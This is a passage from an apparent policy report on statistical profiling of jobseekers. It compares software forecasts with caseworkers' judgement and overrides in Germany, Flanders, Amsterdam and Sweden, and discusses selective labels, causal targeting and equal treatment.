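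Combining the forecasts worked better than using any one alone. The software's yes-or-no forecast explained 8.4% of the variation in who found work. This rose to 10.2% when the caseworkers' forecasts were added, 13.0% when the jobseekers' were added instead, and 14.0% when all three were combined. Jobseekers evidently know things that the records do not contain, such as the job that a former manager has promised the warehouse worker. The best simple rule was to predict a job only if both the software and the jobseeker predicted one. It was right 66.2% of the time, and adding the caseworker's forecast made no difference.

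Van den Berg and colleagues had too few people to test this combination on a fresh sample, so it may do less well elsewhere. An independent company asked the question and promised confidentiality, but if jobseekers knew that a pessimistic answer could get them a place on a course, or that an optimistic answer could get them out of a compulsory course, some would surely change what they said. The researchers recommend that agencies collect such answers, but not through the caseworker.

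More data of the usual kind would probably not improve the forecasts much. When the researchers gave the software more than 1,800 variables, including monthly work histories going back 25 years, it did little better than with the first 100 or so. Whether somebody finds a job by a certain date also depends on events that happen after the caseworker or the computer makes the forecast.

Models elsewhere have similarly modest accuracy. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) compared three ways of labelling about a third of new Flemish jobseekers as high-risk. A lottery classified 50.2% of people correctly, a rule that picked those with little education classified 58% correctly, and the employment service's statistical model classified 66% correctly. Using education alone therefore achieved about half of the model's improvement over the lottery.

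In the United States, researchers have compared state profiling models on a scale where 0 means no better than a lottery and 1 means perfect prediction. The best scored around 0.25 and the worst below 0.1. If 20% of all claimants use up their benefits before finding work, a score of 0.25 means that 40% of the claimants ranked in the top fifth for risk will do so. That is twice the rate from a lottery, but 60% of those selected would not have used up their benefits.

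Caseworkers look better in Flanders than in Germany. In *Risk scores for long-term unemployment and the assignment to job search counseling*, Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn (2024) compared jobseekers whom the algorithm selected for counselling with those whom counsellors selected and those who chose it themselves. The algorithm accounted for only a small fraction of assignments. Counsellors appeared to have valuable information about people's prospects that the risk score did not capture.

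The two results may differ less than they seem to. The German caseworkers also knew something missing from the records, because the researchers could not fully predict their forecasts from administrative data. But the data recorded those forecasts only as yes or no, so a caseworker who put a client's chances at 55% gave the same answer as one who put them at 95%. The Flemish counsellors were choosing people for a service, which may have drawn on more of their knowledge. But they may have used it to pick people with poor prospects, or people who would be pleasant to work with, rather than those counselling would help.

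### The outcome that nobody observes

Measuring how much a programme helps someone would require seeing that person's future both with and without it, but the agency sees only one. Suppose 100 jobseekers look identical in the agency's records. Caseworkers put 40 of them on a course and leave the other 60 without help. Six months later, 20 of the 40 (50%) and 24 of the 60 (40%) have found work. The course seems to have raised the chance of finding a job by ten percentage points.

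That is correct only if the 40 would otherwise have done as well as the 60. The caseworkers may have known things about them that are not in the records.

| Whom the caseworkers picked | Jobs the 40 would have found anyway | Jobs the course added |
|---|---|---|
| People with average prospects | 16 | 4 |
| People with poor prospects | 8 | 12 |
| People with good prospects | 22 | −2 |

All three rows fit the agency's records perfectly, including the last, in which the course did harm. This is the selective labels problem. A model learns from recorded outcomes, called labels, and past decisions about whom to help determine which outcomes the agency can record.

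The problem affects predictions of risk as well. A model trained on all 100 people predicts that 44% of them will find work. If the caseworkers had picked those with poor prospects, only 32% would have found work without the course. The model then underestimates the risk because the help was effective. If an agency stopped helping such people because their scores were good, fewer of them would find work than the model predicted.

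It also makes comparisons between caseworkers and software hard to judge. If a caseworker foresees that a man will stay unemployed, finds him a suitable course, and he gets a job, the German method counts her forecast as a mistake. Some of the caseworkers' errors may therefore have been successes, but the published comparison doesn't show how many. The software has some advantage here because it was trained on data about people who had received the usual help a year earlier.

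People who get help can differ greatly from people who don't, even before any programme begins. Goller, Lechner and colleagues (2021), in *Active labor market policies for the long-term unemployed*, studied Germans on means-tested benefits, most of them long-term unemployed. Men who started one of three programmes in early 2010 averaged 250 days in regular employment over the next three years, compared with 181 for men who did not. But the participants had already worked 69 days more than the others in the five years before, so the later gap, also 69 days, can't simply be the effect of the programmes.

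The cleanest remedy is to choose at random who gets help. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003) used a tie-breaking experiment in the United States, where profiling scores determined which benefit claimants had to attend employment services. When there were too few places for everyone with the same score, a random draw decided who had to attend. Those who had to attend spent about 2.2 fewer weeks on benefit and later earned about $1,000 more than those who did not. This field result applies only to people near the cutoff, so an agency cannot use it to judge whether people with much higher or lower scores would have gained more.

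### Finding the people whom a programme helps

Most comparisons of caseworkers' choices with a statistical rule are simulations. Researchers use records of past jobseekers to estimate how each person would have fared in each programme, then reassign people on paper and add up the predicted outcomes. The gains are only as reliable as these estimates, and they do not show whether caseworkers could persuade jobseekers to attend the programmes they were reassigned to.

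Lechner and Smith (2007), in *What is the value added by caseworkers?*, compared caseworkers' choices with random assignment and statistical rules in Switzerland, where caseworkers in 1998 were free to choose among many kinds of programme. The jobseekers ended up with roughly the same employment rate as if the agency had assigned them to the programmes at random. Statistical rules based on their recorded characteristics would have done substantially better, even without adding places to the more effective programmes. Lechner and Smith estimated the effects by matching people in different programmes who looked alike in unusually detailed unemployment and social security records. The later Swiss pilot could have tested such rules on real jobseekers, but its caseworkers did not follow the recommendations.

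Newer studies use causal machine learning. A causal forest groups people by the estimated effect of a programme, whereas an ordinary random forest groups them by their outcomes. The effect is estimated by comparing the outcomes of participants with those of similar non-participants. For instance, a course might add two months of work for people without a school certificate and none for graduates. Repeating this over many trees gives an estimate for each person.

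In *Priority to Unemployed Immigrants?*, Cockx, Lechner and Bollens (2019) applied the method to about 60,000 people in Flanders who had lost their jobs between December 2014 and June 2016. Vocational training of less than six months increased time in work by an average of 3.4 months over the 30 months after the training began. Longer vocational training added only one month. Orientation training, which helps people settle on an occupation, reduced time in work by 1.4 months. People on a course have less time to look for a job, and the time in work they lose at first can take a long time to make up.

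Training helped recent migrants who spoke little Dutch the most, and it generally helped people with more education less. When Cockx and colleagues simulated giving the existing places to the people with most to gain, participants worked about five months more over the 30 months. Simple rules, such as giving priority to people with low employability, achieved about half of this gain. An agency might well prefer such a rule because caseworkers and jobseekers can understand it, but a rule that in practice favours recent migrants also raises questions of equal treatment.

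The German simulations found smaller gains. Goller and colleagues used data on over 300,000 people and estimated that all three programmes helped on average, with private placement services helping most. A random allocation would have done as well as the actual one. The best allocation the software could find would have made the effects 14% larger for the people it moved, and a short, transparent rule would have made them 6% larger. People with worse work histories tended to gain more from the programmes, but participants had better work histories on average. Job centres may have put forward the more promising candidates, as Polish offices did, or those candidates may have been more willing to take part.

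All this assumes that, among people who look alike in the records, taking part in a programme is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. Economists call this assumption unconfoundedness. Detailed work histories make it more plausible, since they partly reflect motivation and health. Researchers can also run a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there cannot be one. If the test finds one, participants must have differed from non-participants in ways that the records missed.

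Two programmes failed these tests or came under suspicion, and the researchers left them out of the main results. They were training inside firms in Germany and intensive counselling in Flanders, which is close to the service for which Ernst and colleagues found that counsellors use private information. The more caseworkers know that the records do not contain, the less one can trust an estimate from those records that caseworkers choose badly. Leaving the two programmes out does not show that caseworkers chose well in the programmes that passed, but it means the simulations cover the cases in which private knowledge seemed to matter least.

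### What happened when caseworkers could choose freely

A field experiment in Amsterdam avoids this weakness. Bolhaar, Ketel and van der Klaauw (2019), in *Caseworker's discretion and the effectiveness of welfare-to-work programs*, worked with the city's welfare agency to study new social assistance recipients who seemed able to find work within six months. The experiment randomly assigned each caseworker one of five policies to follow for clients who arrived in a given three-month period. Caseworkers could choose freely, offer no support, or concentrate on one of three services: regular counselling, an eight-week job search course, or matching clients to vacancies. The office assigned new clients to whichever caseworker had the lightest load.

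Clients whose caseworkers chose freely left benefits sooner than clients who got no support, which shows that the agency's services as a whole did some good. But clients whose caseworkers focused on direct matching did at least as well. If caseworkers had given each client the most suitable service, free choice should have beaten every standard policy.

The job search course was worse than no help. Under the policy that favoured it, people earned about €1,800 less in their first year than people the agency left alone. Caseworkers who were free to choose still sent 8% of their clients to the course. In two of the four offices analysed, they were more likely to send less vulnerable clients, whom it seems to have harmed most.

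Almost all the caseworkers agreed that a client's individual characteristics mattered, and they said they did not use one approach for everyone. Yet when the researchers described seven imaginary clients, caseworkers disagreed about what each one needed. Those who used a service often got no better results from it than those who rarely did, so they had not simply specialised in what they were good at. Bolhaar and colleagues presented the results at every office, but the caseworkers still did not switch to the more effective services.

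The experiment did not use an algorithm to choose services, so it cannot show that one would have chosen better. It found only limited signs that any service worked better for some clients than for others. Where a service's effect varies little between clients, neither caseworkers nor algorithms can gain much from elaborate matching, and an agency does better to find out which service works and offer it widely. Caseworkers could still depart from the matching policy when it didn't suit a client, and only half of the clients under it were matched to a vacancy. Giving caseworkers free choice did not improve on this strong default.

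### Need or gain?

An agency that can estimate both risk and responsiveness still has to decide which matters more. Rambjer, who has studied overrides in Sweden's employment service, expresses the choice as a rule. Help a person if

α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)γ

exceeds a threshold. Here y₀ is the person's chance of finding work without help, so 1 − y₀ is their unemployment risk, and γ is their responsiveness. The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and states how much the agency cares about need. At α = 1 it looks only at risk, as most profiling systems do, and at α = 0 it looks only at what the programme would achieve. The threshold depends on the number of places, and it rises when money is short.

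Two jobseekers, A and B, are candidates for one place on a programme. A has a 0.20 chance of finding work without help, and the programme would raise that by 0.01. B has a 0.50 chance, and the programme would raise that by 0.10. A's total is 0.80α + 0.01(1 − α), or 0.01 + 0.79α. B's is 0.50α + 0.10(1 − α), or 0.10 + 0.40α.

| Weight on need (α) | A's total | B's total | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
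| 0 | 0.010 | 0.100 | B |
| 0.10 | 0.089 | 0.140 | B |
| 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.300 | A |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.500 | A |

The totals are equal when 0.39α = 0.09, or when α is about 0.23. B gets the place if α is lower than that, and A gets it if α is higher. Over 100 places, helping people like B produces ten additional jobs and helping people like A produces one, so an agency with an α above 0.23 gives up nine jobs to reach people who are worse off.

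Some agencies would accept that trade-off, for example because they think everyone in serious difficulty is owed an attempt, but they should know they are making it. A weight of 0.50 favours A by a wide margin here, despite sounding like an even compromise. The two people differ by 0.30 in risk but only by 0.09 in responsiveness. Wherever risk varies much more than programme effects do, equal weights will largely reproduce a ranking by risk.

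The rule can even recommend a programme that would harm the jobseeker. A third person, C, might have the same 0.20 chance as A but be set back by 0.05 by the programme. At α = 0.50, C's total would be 0.375, which still puts C ahead of B. Such programmes exist, as Amsterdam's job search course shows, so an agency using the rule would need to add a condition that γ is above zero.

Responsiveness is also harder to estimate than risk, because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. If 100 people like B were randomly assigned to the programme and 100 to no help, the margin of error on γ would be about 14 percentage points in either direction, which is more than B's gain of ten points. With 1,000 people in each group, it would still be more than four points. Software that ranks people by their estimated gain may therefore be ranking them partly by chance.

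The weight also matters when judging caseworkers. The Swiss, Flemish and German simulations measured success by employment, which is equivalent to setting α at 0. A caseworker who deliberately gave places to the neediest clients might do badly by that standard, even if she knew them well. That defence is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't fit the German figures, where participants had better work histories than non-participants.

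How much an agency gives up by putting need first depends on the programme. In the Flemish training courses and the German programmes, people with weaker prospects tended to gain more, so those most in need were often those who would benefit most. Job search counselling seems to be different. Ernst, Mueller and Spinnewijn reported in October 2026 that it shortens the search for work but does little for the jobseekers most likely to stay unemployed for a long time, according to a summary from STICERD, a research centre at the London School of Economics (*VOXEU Column by Johannes Spinnewijn and co-authors*, 2026). If so, an agency that uses a risk score to allocate counselling would direct it to the people it helps least.

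The three economists conclude that agencies could make scarce support substantially more effective by predicting both risk and responsiveness. They also say that the people hardest to help need a different kind of support. Without it, an agency that stopped giving people like A counselling that doesn't help them would leave them with nothing. A caseworker may be better placed than the software to identify what is missing, since a model can only estimate the effects of programmes the agency has already run.

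Better choices also cannot make up for a shortage of places. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) argue that agencies should compare the value of better predictions with the value of helping more people. Suppose an agency has ten places for people at high risk, and six of the ten people it picks are at high risk. A better model might raise this to seven. Five more places, filled using the old model, would raise it to about nine. In a simplified mathematical model they discuss, extra places are worth far more than extra accuracy when an agency can help only a small share of people. However, they stress that the answer depends on each agency's data, budget and starting point.

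Only about 6% of the jobseekers in the Flemish analysis had started one of the three training programmes. When the simulation gave those same places to the people who would gain most, time in work rose by an average of nine days per jobseeker over two and a half years. With unlimited places, it rose by 3.3 months.

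## Do jobseekers do better when caseworkers override the algorithm?

Most agencies that use software give caseworkers some freedom to override its recommendations. It therefore matters more to a jobseeker whether the overrides improve on the recommendations than whether a caseworker alone would choose better than the software alone. A mediocre forecaster could still help jobseekers by overriding only when he knew something decisive, such as the warehouse worker's promised job.

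Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, tested whether overrides help jobseekers, using real decisions in Sweden's public employment service. She compared jobseekers' outcomes with an estimate of what they would have been if caseworkers had followed every recommendation, and found that overrides made outcomes slightly worse on average. The main finding was unchanged when she defended the thesis containing the study in June 2026, according to Uppsala University's *Lovisa Rambjer defended her doctoral thesis on 1 June* (2026). The Swedish evaluation institute IFAU still lists Fredriksson and Rambjer's *Prediction versus discretion* as current research, so the estimates may still change.

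### How the Swedish tool sorts people

A political agreement in 2019 gave most job search assistance in Sweden to private firms. The agency's budget fell, it closed local offices, and its caseworkers' main job became deciding what kind of support a person may have. The profiling tool was introduced in early 2020 as part of the same reform, partly to direct programmes to people at high risk of long-term unemployment.

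A jobseeker registers online and books a remote meeting, usually within two weeks. The tool combines 26 inputs. Some come from the jobseeker, including age, sex, country of birth, disability, education and desired occupation. Others come from the agency's records of earlier unemployment and programmes, and several describe the jobseeker's postcode, such as its unemployment rate and median income. The tool predicts the chance of finding a full-time job within six months and the chance of finding a part-time one, then adds the two. The score runs from 0 to 1 and ranks people, but it is not a probability.

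Cut-offs turn the score into one of three recommendations. In 2022 the tool recommended intensive support, such as training or a language course, to people who scored below 0.20, and independent search with digital self-service to almost everyone else. A second, higher cut-off applied to people who had been unemployed for more than 250 days (180 days from 8 September). The tool recommended job search assistance from a private provider to those who scored between the two cut-offs. The higher cut-off rose with time, so a person could become eligible for help without any change in their score. Caseworkers saw only the recommendation, so they could not see whether someone recommended for independent search had scored 0.21 or 0.90.

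The tool classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. Its designers could use only data from one database and could not verify what jobseekers had entered, so the model relied heavily on postcodes and distinguished poorly between neighbours. The outcome data used to train it were also unreliable. When the agency checked files by hand, 20–25% of them contained a note, missing from the registers, that the person had found work or begun studying.

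Caseworkers could move people freely between independent search and intensive support. They needed a committee's approval to move someone from either of these into job search assistance. To move someone out of job search assistance, they had to record a reason, and the agency strongly advised them against such moves.

The agency replaced the model in April 2023. The new one uses time unemployed as an input, is 74.9% accurate and lists the factors that weighed most in each prediction. The agency dropped the approval rule at the same time, and caseworkers may now override in any direction. The tool remains in use. *Too Far Away from the Job Market* analyses the wording of its decision letters. Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) reports that the data protection authority announced an inspection in November 2026.

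### Which recommendations caseworkers rejected

Rambjer's data cover 2022, when the old model and rules still applied. They record what caseworkers did with each recommendation, for a sample slightly larger than the one in her main analysis.

| Recommendation | Independent search | Job search assistance | Intensive support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 107,865 | 0 | 10,953 |
| Job search assistance | 2,798 | 2,262 | 2,008 |
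| Intensive support | 4,034 | 0 | 1,443 |

The two zeros occurred where the approval rule applied. Requiring a written justification made overrides rare in Poland, and a committee seems to have stopped them altogether in Sweden.

Rambjer counts a decision as an override only if the caseworker changes the recommendation from independent search to any kind of programme, or the reverse. By that definition, caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations. Caseworkers and software both left most people to search alone, so they would often have agreed by chance. If caseworkers had chosen the same number of people for programmes at random, they would have overridden about 20% of recommendations. In practice, they rejected more than half of the recommendations for a programme.

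Caseworkers were most sceptical of the algorithm near the cut-off, and just below it they overrode about 70% of its recommendations. Jobseekers with almost the same score on either side of the cut-off got opposite recommendations, so if these had influenced caseworkers, the share of jobseekers left to search alone should have jumped at that point. Instead, it rose smoothly. In borderline cases, the recommendation made no visible difference to the support a jobseeker got, much as one would expect from the continuation thesis.

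The agency keeps no single record of the caseworker's decision, so Rambjer inferred most decisions from whether a programme started within three months. This weakness in the counts affects all the results that follow. A jobseeker who was assigned to a course but found a job before it began generally counts as left to search alone. A jobseeker who was left alone in March but started a course in May counts as sent to a programme, even if the first caseworker followed the recommendation.

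### Chance in the booking system

Rambjer uses the way the central offices assign caseworkers to study the effect of overrides. Comparing jobseekers whose recommendations were overridden with the rest would reveal little, because caseworkers choose whom to override. At the central offices, however, jobseekers have no personal caseworker. They pick a time for their meeting but not a person, and the offices spread the meetings among caseworkers who serve the whole country and rotate across all the slots. Whether a jobseeker meets someone who overrides often or rarely is therefore nearly random, which economists call as-if random assignment.

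The data support this. Jobseekers' characteristics, such as age, sex, education and country of birth, explain about 23% of the variation in scores but almost none of the variation in how often the caseworker they met overrides the tool.

The main analysis covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers who each had at least 50 cases in each period. These caseworkers give no job search help, and a separate unit checks whether people are looking for work. So if one caseworker's clients find more jobs than another's, the most likely cause is the decision about who goes on a programme. But caseworkers may also affect outcomes in another way, since they told Rambjer that they could vary how often they contacted people who were searching alone.

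### Whom caseworkers left to search alone

Rambjer first judges the choices by whether help goes to those who need it most. An agency that wants to help people at the highest risk of unemployment should leave alone those most likely to find work, so if it chooses well, many of the people it leaves alone will get jobs. Comparing success rates is fair only when the same share of clients is left alone, because a caseworker who leaves alone just the ten most promising clients out of 100 will have a high success rate without much skill.

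The software's success rate has to be estimated, because nobody knows how people sent to programmes by caseworkers would have fared without the programmes (the selective labels problem). Rambjer uses a method that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed to study judges in pretrial hearings. Suppose the software would leave alone everyone with a score above 0.30. One caseworker leaves 80% of these people alone, and 60% of those left alone find work. Another leaves 90% alone, and 58% of those find work. Extending a straight line through these two points gives 56% for a caseworker who leaves everyone in this group alone. Because jobseekers are assigned to caseworkers at random, this is also the estimated success rate for the software with this group. Rambjer repeats the calculation with all the caseworkers at many cut-offs to estimate the software's success rate at every share of people left alone.

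| Who chose | Job finding among those left alone, compared with a random choice |
|---|---|
| Software, by its original score | 2.8 points higher |
| Software, with the agency's cut-offs | 1.8 points higher |
| Caseworkers | 0.5 points higher |

Job finding here means full-time work within six months. At equal shares, the caseworkers' rate was 1.3 percentage points below that of the software as the agency used it. Only 20% of caseworkers beat it, though 71% did better than a random choice. (One sentence in the paper puts caseworkers half a point below random choice, but its table and the other differences put them above.)

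This gap doesn't show up in the raw averages. Among people whom caseworkers left alone, 56.5% found work, and the rate would have been 56.6% if the software had chosen whom to leave alone. But caseworkers were more selective, leaving 87.4% of people alone when the software would have left 91%, so their rate should have been higher.

The estimate assumes that the line stays straight beyond the caseworkers who left the most clients alone. It doesn't have to extend far, because some caseworkers left 97% of their clients alone. Still, when Rambjer stopped relying on the line and assumed the best and the worst about the missing outcomes, the range was wide enough to include both the caseworkers' result and the software's. The way she inferred decisions probably makes the caseworkers look better, if anything. It counts people who found a job before their course began as left alone, and excludes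 people who were still unemployed when they started a course. Both raise the success rate of the group left alone, so part of the caseworkers' half-point lead over random choice may not be real.

The table also shows that the agency made its own tool less accurate by using cut-offs that rose with time unemployed. These reduced the score's advantage over a random choice by a full point, not much less than the caseworkers' overrides did. Fewer than 5% of caseworkers did better than the original score. The rising cut-offs could affect only about one decision in 20, but they moved places from newer jobseekers with worse prospects to people who had already been unemployed for a long time. This may have been deliberate, because the government had told the agency to give priority to people who were already long-term unemployed as well as those at risk of it. Even so, the designers caused this loss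 of accuracy, and a study of caseworkers alone would have missed it.

### Jobs and earnings

Caseworkers who depart from a ranking by need may be choosing the jobseekers they think a programme will help most. If they choose well, more of their clients should be in work overall, counting both those on programmes and those who are not.

Rambjer therefore relates each jobseeker's employment to how often the caseworker overrode recommendations for other clients:

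full-time employment = β₀ + β₁ × caseworker's override rate + β₂ × share the software would leave alone + error

The second term takes account of small differences in the recommendations that caseworkers happened to receive. The coefficient that matters is β₁, which at six months is −0.105. To get the effect of a typical amount of overriding, one multiplies it by the average override rate:

0.135 × (−0.105) = −0.014

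The share of clients in full-time work at six months is 1.4 percentage points (2.6%) lower for the average caseworker than for one who never overrides the algorithm. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.5 points. Among 1,000 jobseekers, 135 overrides would mean about 14 fewer people in full-time work, or roughly one for every ten overrides.

At 12 months the coefficient is −0.055, or a loss of 0.7 points at the average override rate, which is not statistically significant. Fewer than half the jobseekers were available for this comparison, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 0.7. Earnings were about 3% lower over both periods, or around 2,400 kronor ($250) over six months and 5,400 kronor ($570) over a year. The one-year loss is only just statistically significant, and it is not significant without the second term in the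 equation.

These losses are small, and Rambjer calls the average impact marginal. They are also hard to interpret, because programmes often reduce employment at first. Caseworkers sent 10,953 people to programmes against the recommendation and kept 6,832 out, so a caseworker who overrode often would usually have had more people on courses at six months. That alone could have lowered employment, even if the caseworker chose well.

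When Rambjer leaves out people who were still on a programme at six months, the loss shrinks only slightly, to 1.2 points. This does not remove the full effect of time lost on programmes, because someone who finished a course in month five also missed months of job search and is still counted. Rambjer also separates the number of people sent to programmes from the choice of people, and attributes most of the loss to the choice, which makes it unlikely that caseworkers simply sent too many.

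Splitting the overrides by direction doesn't help, because the estimates are too imprecise. They suggest that moving someone into a programme lowered their chance of full-time work at six months by 16 percentage points and that keeping someone out raised it by 12, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Taken at face value, both would mean that programmes reduced employment over this period, as one would expect if they initially delay people in finding work.

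The Flemish training courses, by comparison, were judged over 30 months. Rambjer's monthly estimates cover 17 months and stay below zero from the third month onwards, but most are not statistically significant. Swedes also disagree about how well the programmes work. An evaluation of the main one, private job search assistance called Rusta och matcha, reported no effect. Svenskt Näringsliv, the employers' federation, replies that the evaluators mistook imprecise estimates for evidence of no effect. It says that 24 of 30 estimates of the effect of participation are positive, with the largest gains among people closer to work. The federation has an interest in the result because it represents private businesses, which now deliver the service. Even if it is right, that would do little to justify the 2022 overrides, which sent people to intensive support instead of Rusta och matcha.

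### What caseworkers knew

The reasons caseworkers recorded show more about their judgement than the averages do. Caseworkers typed most of them by hand, and Rambjer read and sorted them. The rates below are the share of people in full-time employment within six months, among those whom caseworkers left to look for work on their own against the algorithm's recommendation. They are calculated from her comparison with an average of 55.6%.

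| Recorded reason | People | Found full-time work |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job already or will start one soon | 1,164 | 79% |
| Good job prospects | 502 | 62% |
| Gets help from a transition organisation | 295 | 39% |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | 38% |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 24% |
| All overrides to independent search | 6,607 | 55% |

The warehouse worker would belong in the first row, among people who found work far more often than average.

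Caseworkers who cited good prospects were right 6.8 points more often than chance. Rambjer concludes that bad forecasting cannot explain the whole shortfall and that caseworkers were probably pursuing something other than need. She treats the 6.8-point figure with caution because these jobseekers had been unemployed for at least six months, which usually lowers the chance of finding a job, but had higher scores than those the tool recommended for intensive support. The figure also comes from a small and particular set of cases, in which a caseworker had to stop and write down why.

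Many of the other overrides involved little judgement. The agency's guidelines treat people as ineligible if they have a job starting within 90 days, sit on a company's board, or get help from a transition organisation (a body run by employers and unions that supports people who lose their jobs). These three reasons account for 1,907 of the 2,604 overrides in the first five rows, or nearly three quarters. The tool uses none of them as inputs. To follow every recommendation, the agency would have had to break its own guidelines or screen these people out first, so caseworkers could not simply have chosen to do so.

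The 195 people who declined the programme did worst. Caseworkers can insist on participation, and jobseekers who still refuse can face a sanction, so the caseworkers chose to let them decline. That was a poor choice judged by need, but it gave these jobseekers some influence over their own case, which neither of Rambjer's two measures includes.

Taken together, the people released from programmes found work almost as often as the average jobseeker, although the software had placed them near the bottom. A rough calculation suggests that caseworkers fell short in choosing whom to add to programmes. Out of 1,000 jobseekers, the software would leave about 904 alone, and about 512 of those would find work. Caseworkers released 52 people into this group, of whom some 28 found work, and moved 83 out of it into programmes. That left 873 people, of whom about 493 found work. This implies that about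 47 of the 83 would have found work on their own (512 + 28 − 493), a rate of 56%, the same as for everyone else the software would have left alone.

This combines figures from slightly different samples and relies on Rambjer's method of inferring decisions, which is open to doubt. But it suggests that caseworkers were fairly good at spotting who did not need a programme and no better than chance at spotting who did. They may instead have picked those 83 because they expected them to respond well to a programme, but the employment results don't show that they succeeded. Rambjer similarly suggests that caseworkers tried to favour jobseekers who would gain more over those in greater need, and failed because the effects of programmes are hard to foresee.

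Cockx and colleagues found that Flemish caseworkers' assignments did about as well as random ones. *From Average Effects to Targeted Assignment* (Mascolo, Bearth and colleagues, 2024) found that Swiss caseworkers' assignments did about as well as random ones or marginally better. The Flemish service judged its caseworkers by how many participants had a job within six months of a course, which rewarded them for choosing people who would have found work anyway.

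Copying the best caseworkers is harder than it sounds. The fifth of caseworkers who did better than the software had no more experience than the rest, earned about the same and overrode it slightly less often, in 12.2% of cases against 13.9%. More of their clients were in work, but this is close to circular. Rambjer classed these caseworkers as successful because the clients whose automated decisions they didn't override found jobs, and those clients were nearly nine in ten of their caseload.

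### Immigrants and natives

The software recommended a programme to 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, a gap of 9.5 percentage points. Caseworkers sent 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives to one, narrowing the gap to 2.6 points. The gap narrowed mostly because caseworkers sent nearly twice as many natives as the software had recommended.

Rambjer regards most of the original gap as bias in favour of immigrants. By her measure, a group's share of places should rise proportionally as its job prospects fall. Immigrants' prospects were worse, but not enough to justify a share more than twice as large. After adjustment, about seven points of the gap remained.

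However, the measure is flawed because a cut-off selects people at the bottom of the range, where groups with similar averages can differ greatly. Suppose 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives have a 0.20 chance of finding work, and everyone else has a 0.60 chance. The averages are then 0.54 and 0.57. A perfectly accurate tool that helped everyone with the lower chance, and nobody else, would produce exactly the Swedish shares. Rambjer's measure would still show a large bias, because it implies that the immigrants' share should be only about 7% higher than the natives'. The real tool was far from accurate, so some of the gap may well be error, but the measure cannot be used to tell how much.

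It is also unclear whether the overrides that narrowed the gap reduced employment more among natives than among immigrants. More overriding was associated with lower employment among natives, by about 1.6 points at six months for the average caseworker. Among immigrants, employment was an estimated 0.9 points lower, but this was not statistically significant. Rambjer did not test the difference between the groups, and at six months it is well within the margin of error. The estimates also cover overrides in both directions, so they do not show that the natives who lost out were the ones caseworkers had added to programmes.

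The study also leaves out local offices, which serve anyone who needs an interpreter or lacks an electronic identity, so the immigrants it covers are not typical of all the immigrants the agency serves.

### Would a ban on overrides help?

Rambjer compares caseworkers who use the software with the software alone. Comparing them with caseworkers who have no software could give a quite different answer. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports an experiment in American child protection that randomly gave teams access to an algorithm when they decided which reports to investigate, and left them free to disagree with it. With the algorithm available, fewer children went to hospital for injuries related to maltreatment, especially in disadvantaged groups, according to a summary in Stockholm University's *New Working Paper*. This doesn't contradict the Swedish finding, because people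 with software may do better than people without it and still do worse than the software alone.

A trial can also test the recommendations themselves, rather than how caseworkers respond to them. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports a Swiss trial that randomly gave refugee cases either a canton recommended by an algorithm or one drawn by lot, under the same quotas. It followed 2,000 cases for three years and found that the algorithm's recommendations raised employment. This shows how the recommendations affect employment as officials actually use them, but not whether officials were right when they rejected one.

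A ban on overrides would also change caseworkers' behaviour, which the Swedish estimate treats as fixed. Caseworkers could already correct a jobseeker's details and run the tool again, and about 5% of the profilings at first meetings changed the recommendation. Some of what is attributed to the software may therefore be the result of caseworkers' corrections. A ban would give caseworkers a stronger motive to change the data to get the result they wanted, as caseworkers in Poland did.

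Caseworkers probably had little opportunity in this setting to use their discretion well. They met jobseekers remotely, and the next review, six months later, was with whichever caseworker was free. The study leaves out people aged 16–24 and those with earlier long-term unemployment who went to special programmes, as well as everyone at the local offices, where prospects are generally worse. A caseworker who meets someone with several problems in person may learn more that the records lack, but these data can't show whether overrides are better in that setting.

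These caseworkers also controlled only access to help and did not provide it themselves. Who the caseworker was mattered more when Swedish caseworkers had a larger part in the process. In *What makes a good caseworker?*, Cederlöf, Söderström and Vikström (2021) found sizeable differences in how much individual caseworkers improved jobseekers' outcomes, partly because of their strategies. Jobseekers did better with a caseworker of the same gender or with similar labour market experience. Caseworkers' discretion over monitoring can also affect jobseekers. In a companion study with Vikström and Uhlendorff, Rambjer finds that caseworkers who judge job search reports more strictly impose more sanctions, and that their clients search harder and find work sooner.

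The recorded reasons suggest a narrower restriction than a ban on overrides. An agency could build known job offers and eligibility rules into the tool, let caseworkers release people who don't need a programme, and ask for a reason when they want to send someone the tool would not refer. In 2022 Sweden did nearly the reverse, requiring reasons for releasing people from job search assistance but not for sending them to intensive support. Caseworkers have been free to override in every direction since April 2023, but the agency changed the model in the same month, so comparing jobseekers before and after could not separate the effect of more discretion from that of better predictions.

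## Are jobseekers treated more equally when software assesses them?

A Swedish jobseeker's chance of a place on a programme depended partly on which caseworker was free at the time of the meeting. That seems unfair even if every caseworker decides conscientiously. The main argument for letting software assess people is that the same facts should give the same result, whoever handles the case. According to Zwaenepoel and Zanoni (2025), the Flemish employment service originally introduced its dashboard showing jobseekers' efforts to find work as a way to make decisions fairer.

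Caseworkers judge similar clients differently. In Amsterdam, they disagreed about what the same seven imaginary clients needed. In Sweden, where the booking system gave all caseworkers much the same mix of clients, a client had about a one in eight chance of getting a place on a programme with the average caseworker and a one in 33 chance with the most reluctant. Some of this difference is due to luck, because each caseworker handled only about 150 cases. Luck doesn't explain all of it, though, since a caseworker's override rate helped to predict whether other clients found work.

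Software removes differences in how jobseekers are treated only if it receives the same facts about people in the same situation. In Poland it often didn't, because caseworkers asked the questions differently and chose the answers.

Critics of profiling argue that a rule can be applied consistently and still be unfavourable to one group. A formula that underrates women does so in every office in the country, whereas if one caseworker in ten underrates women, a woman will probably see one who doesn't.

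### One cut-off, two groups

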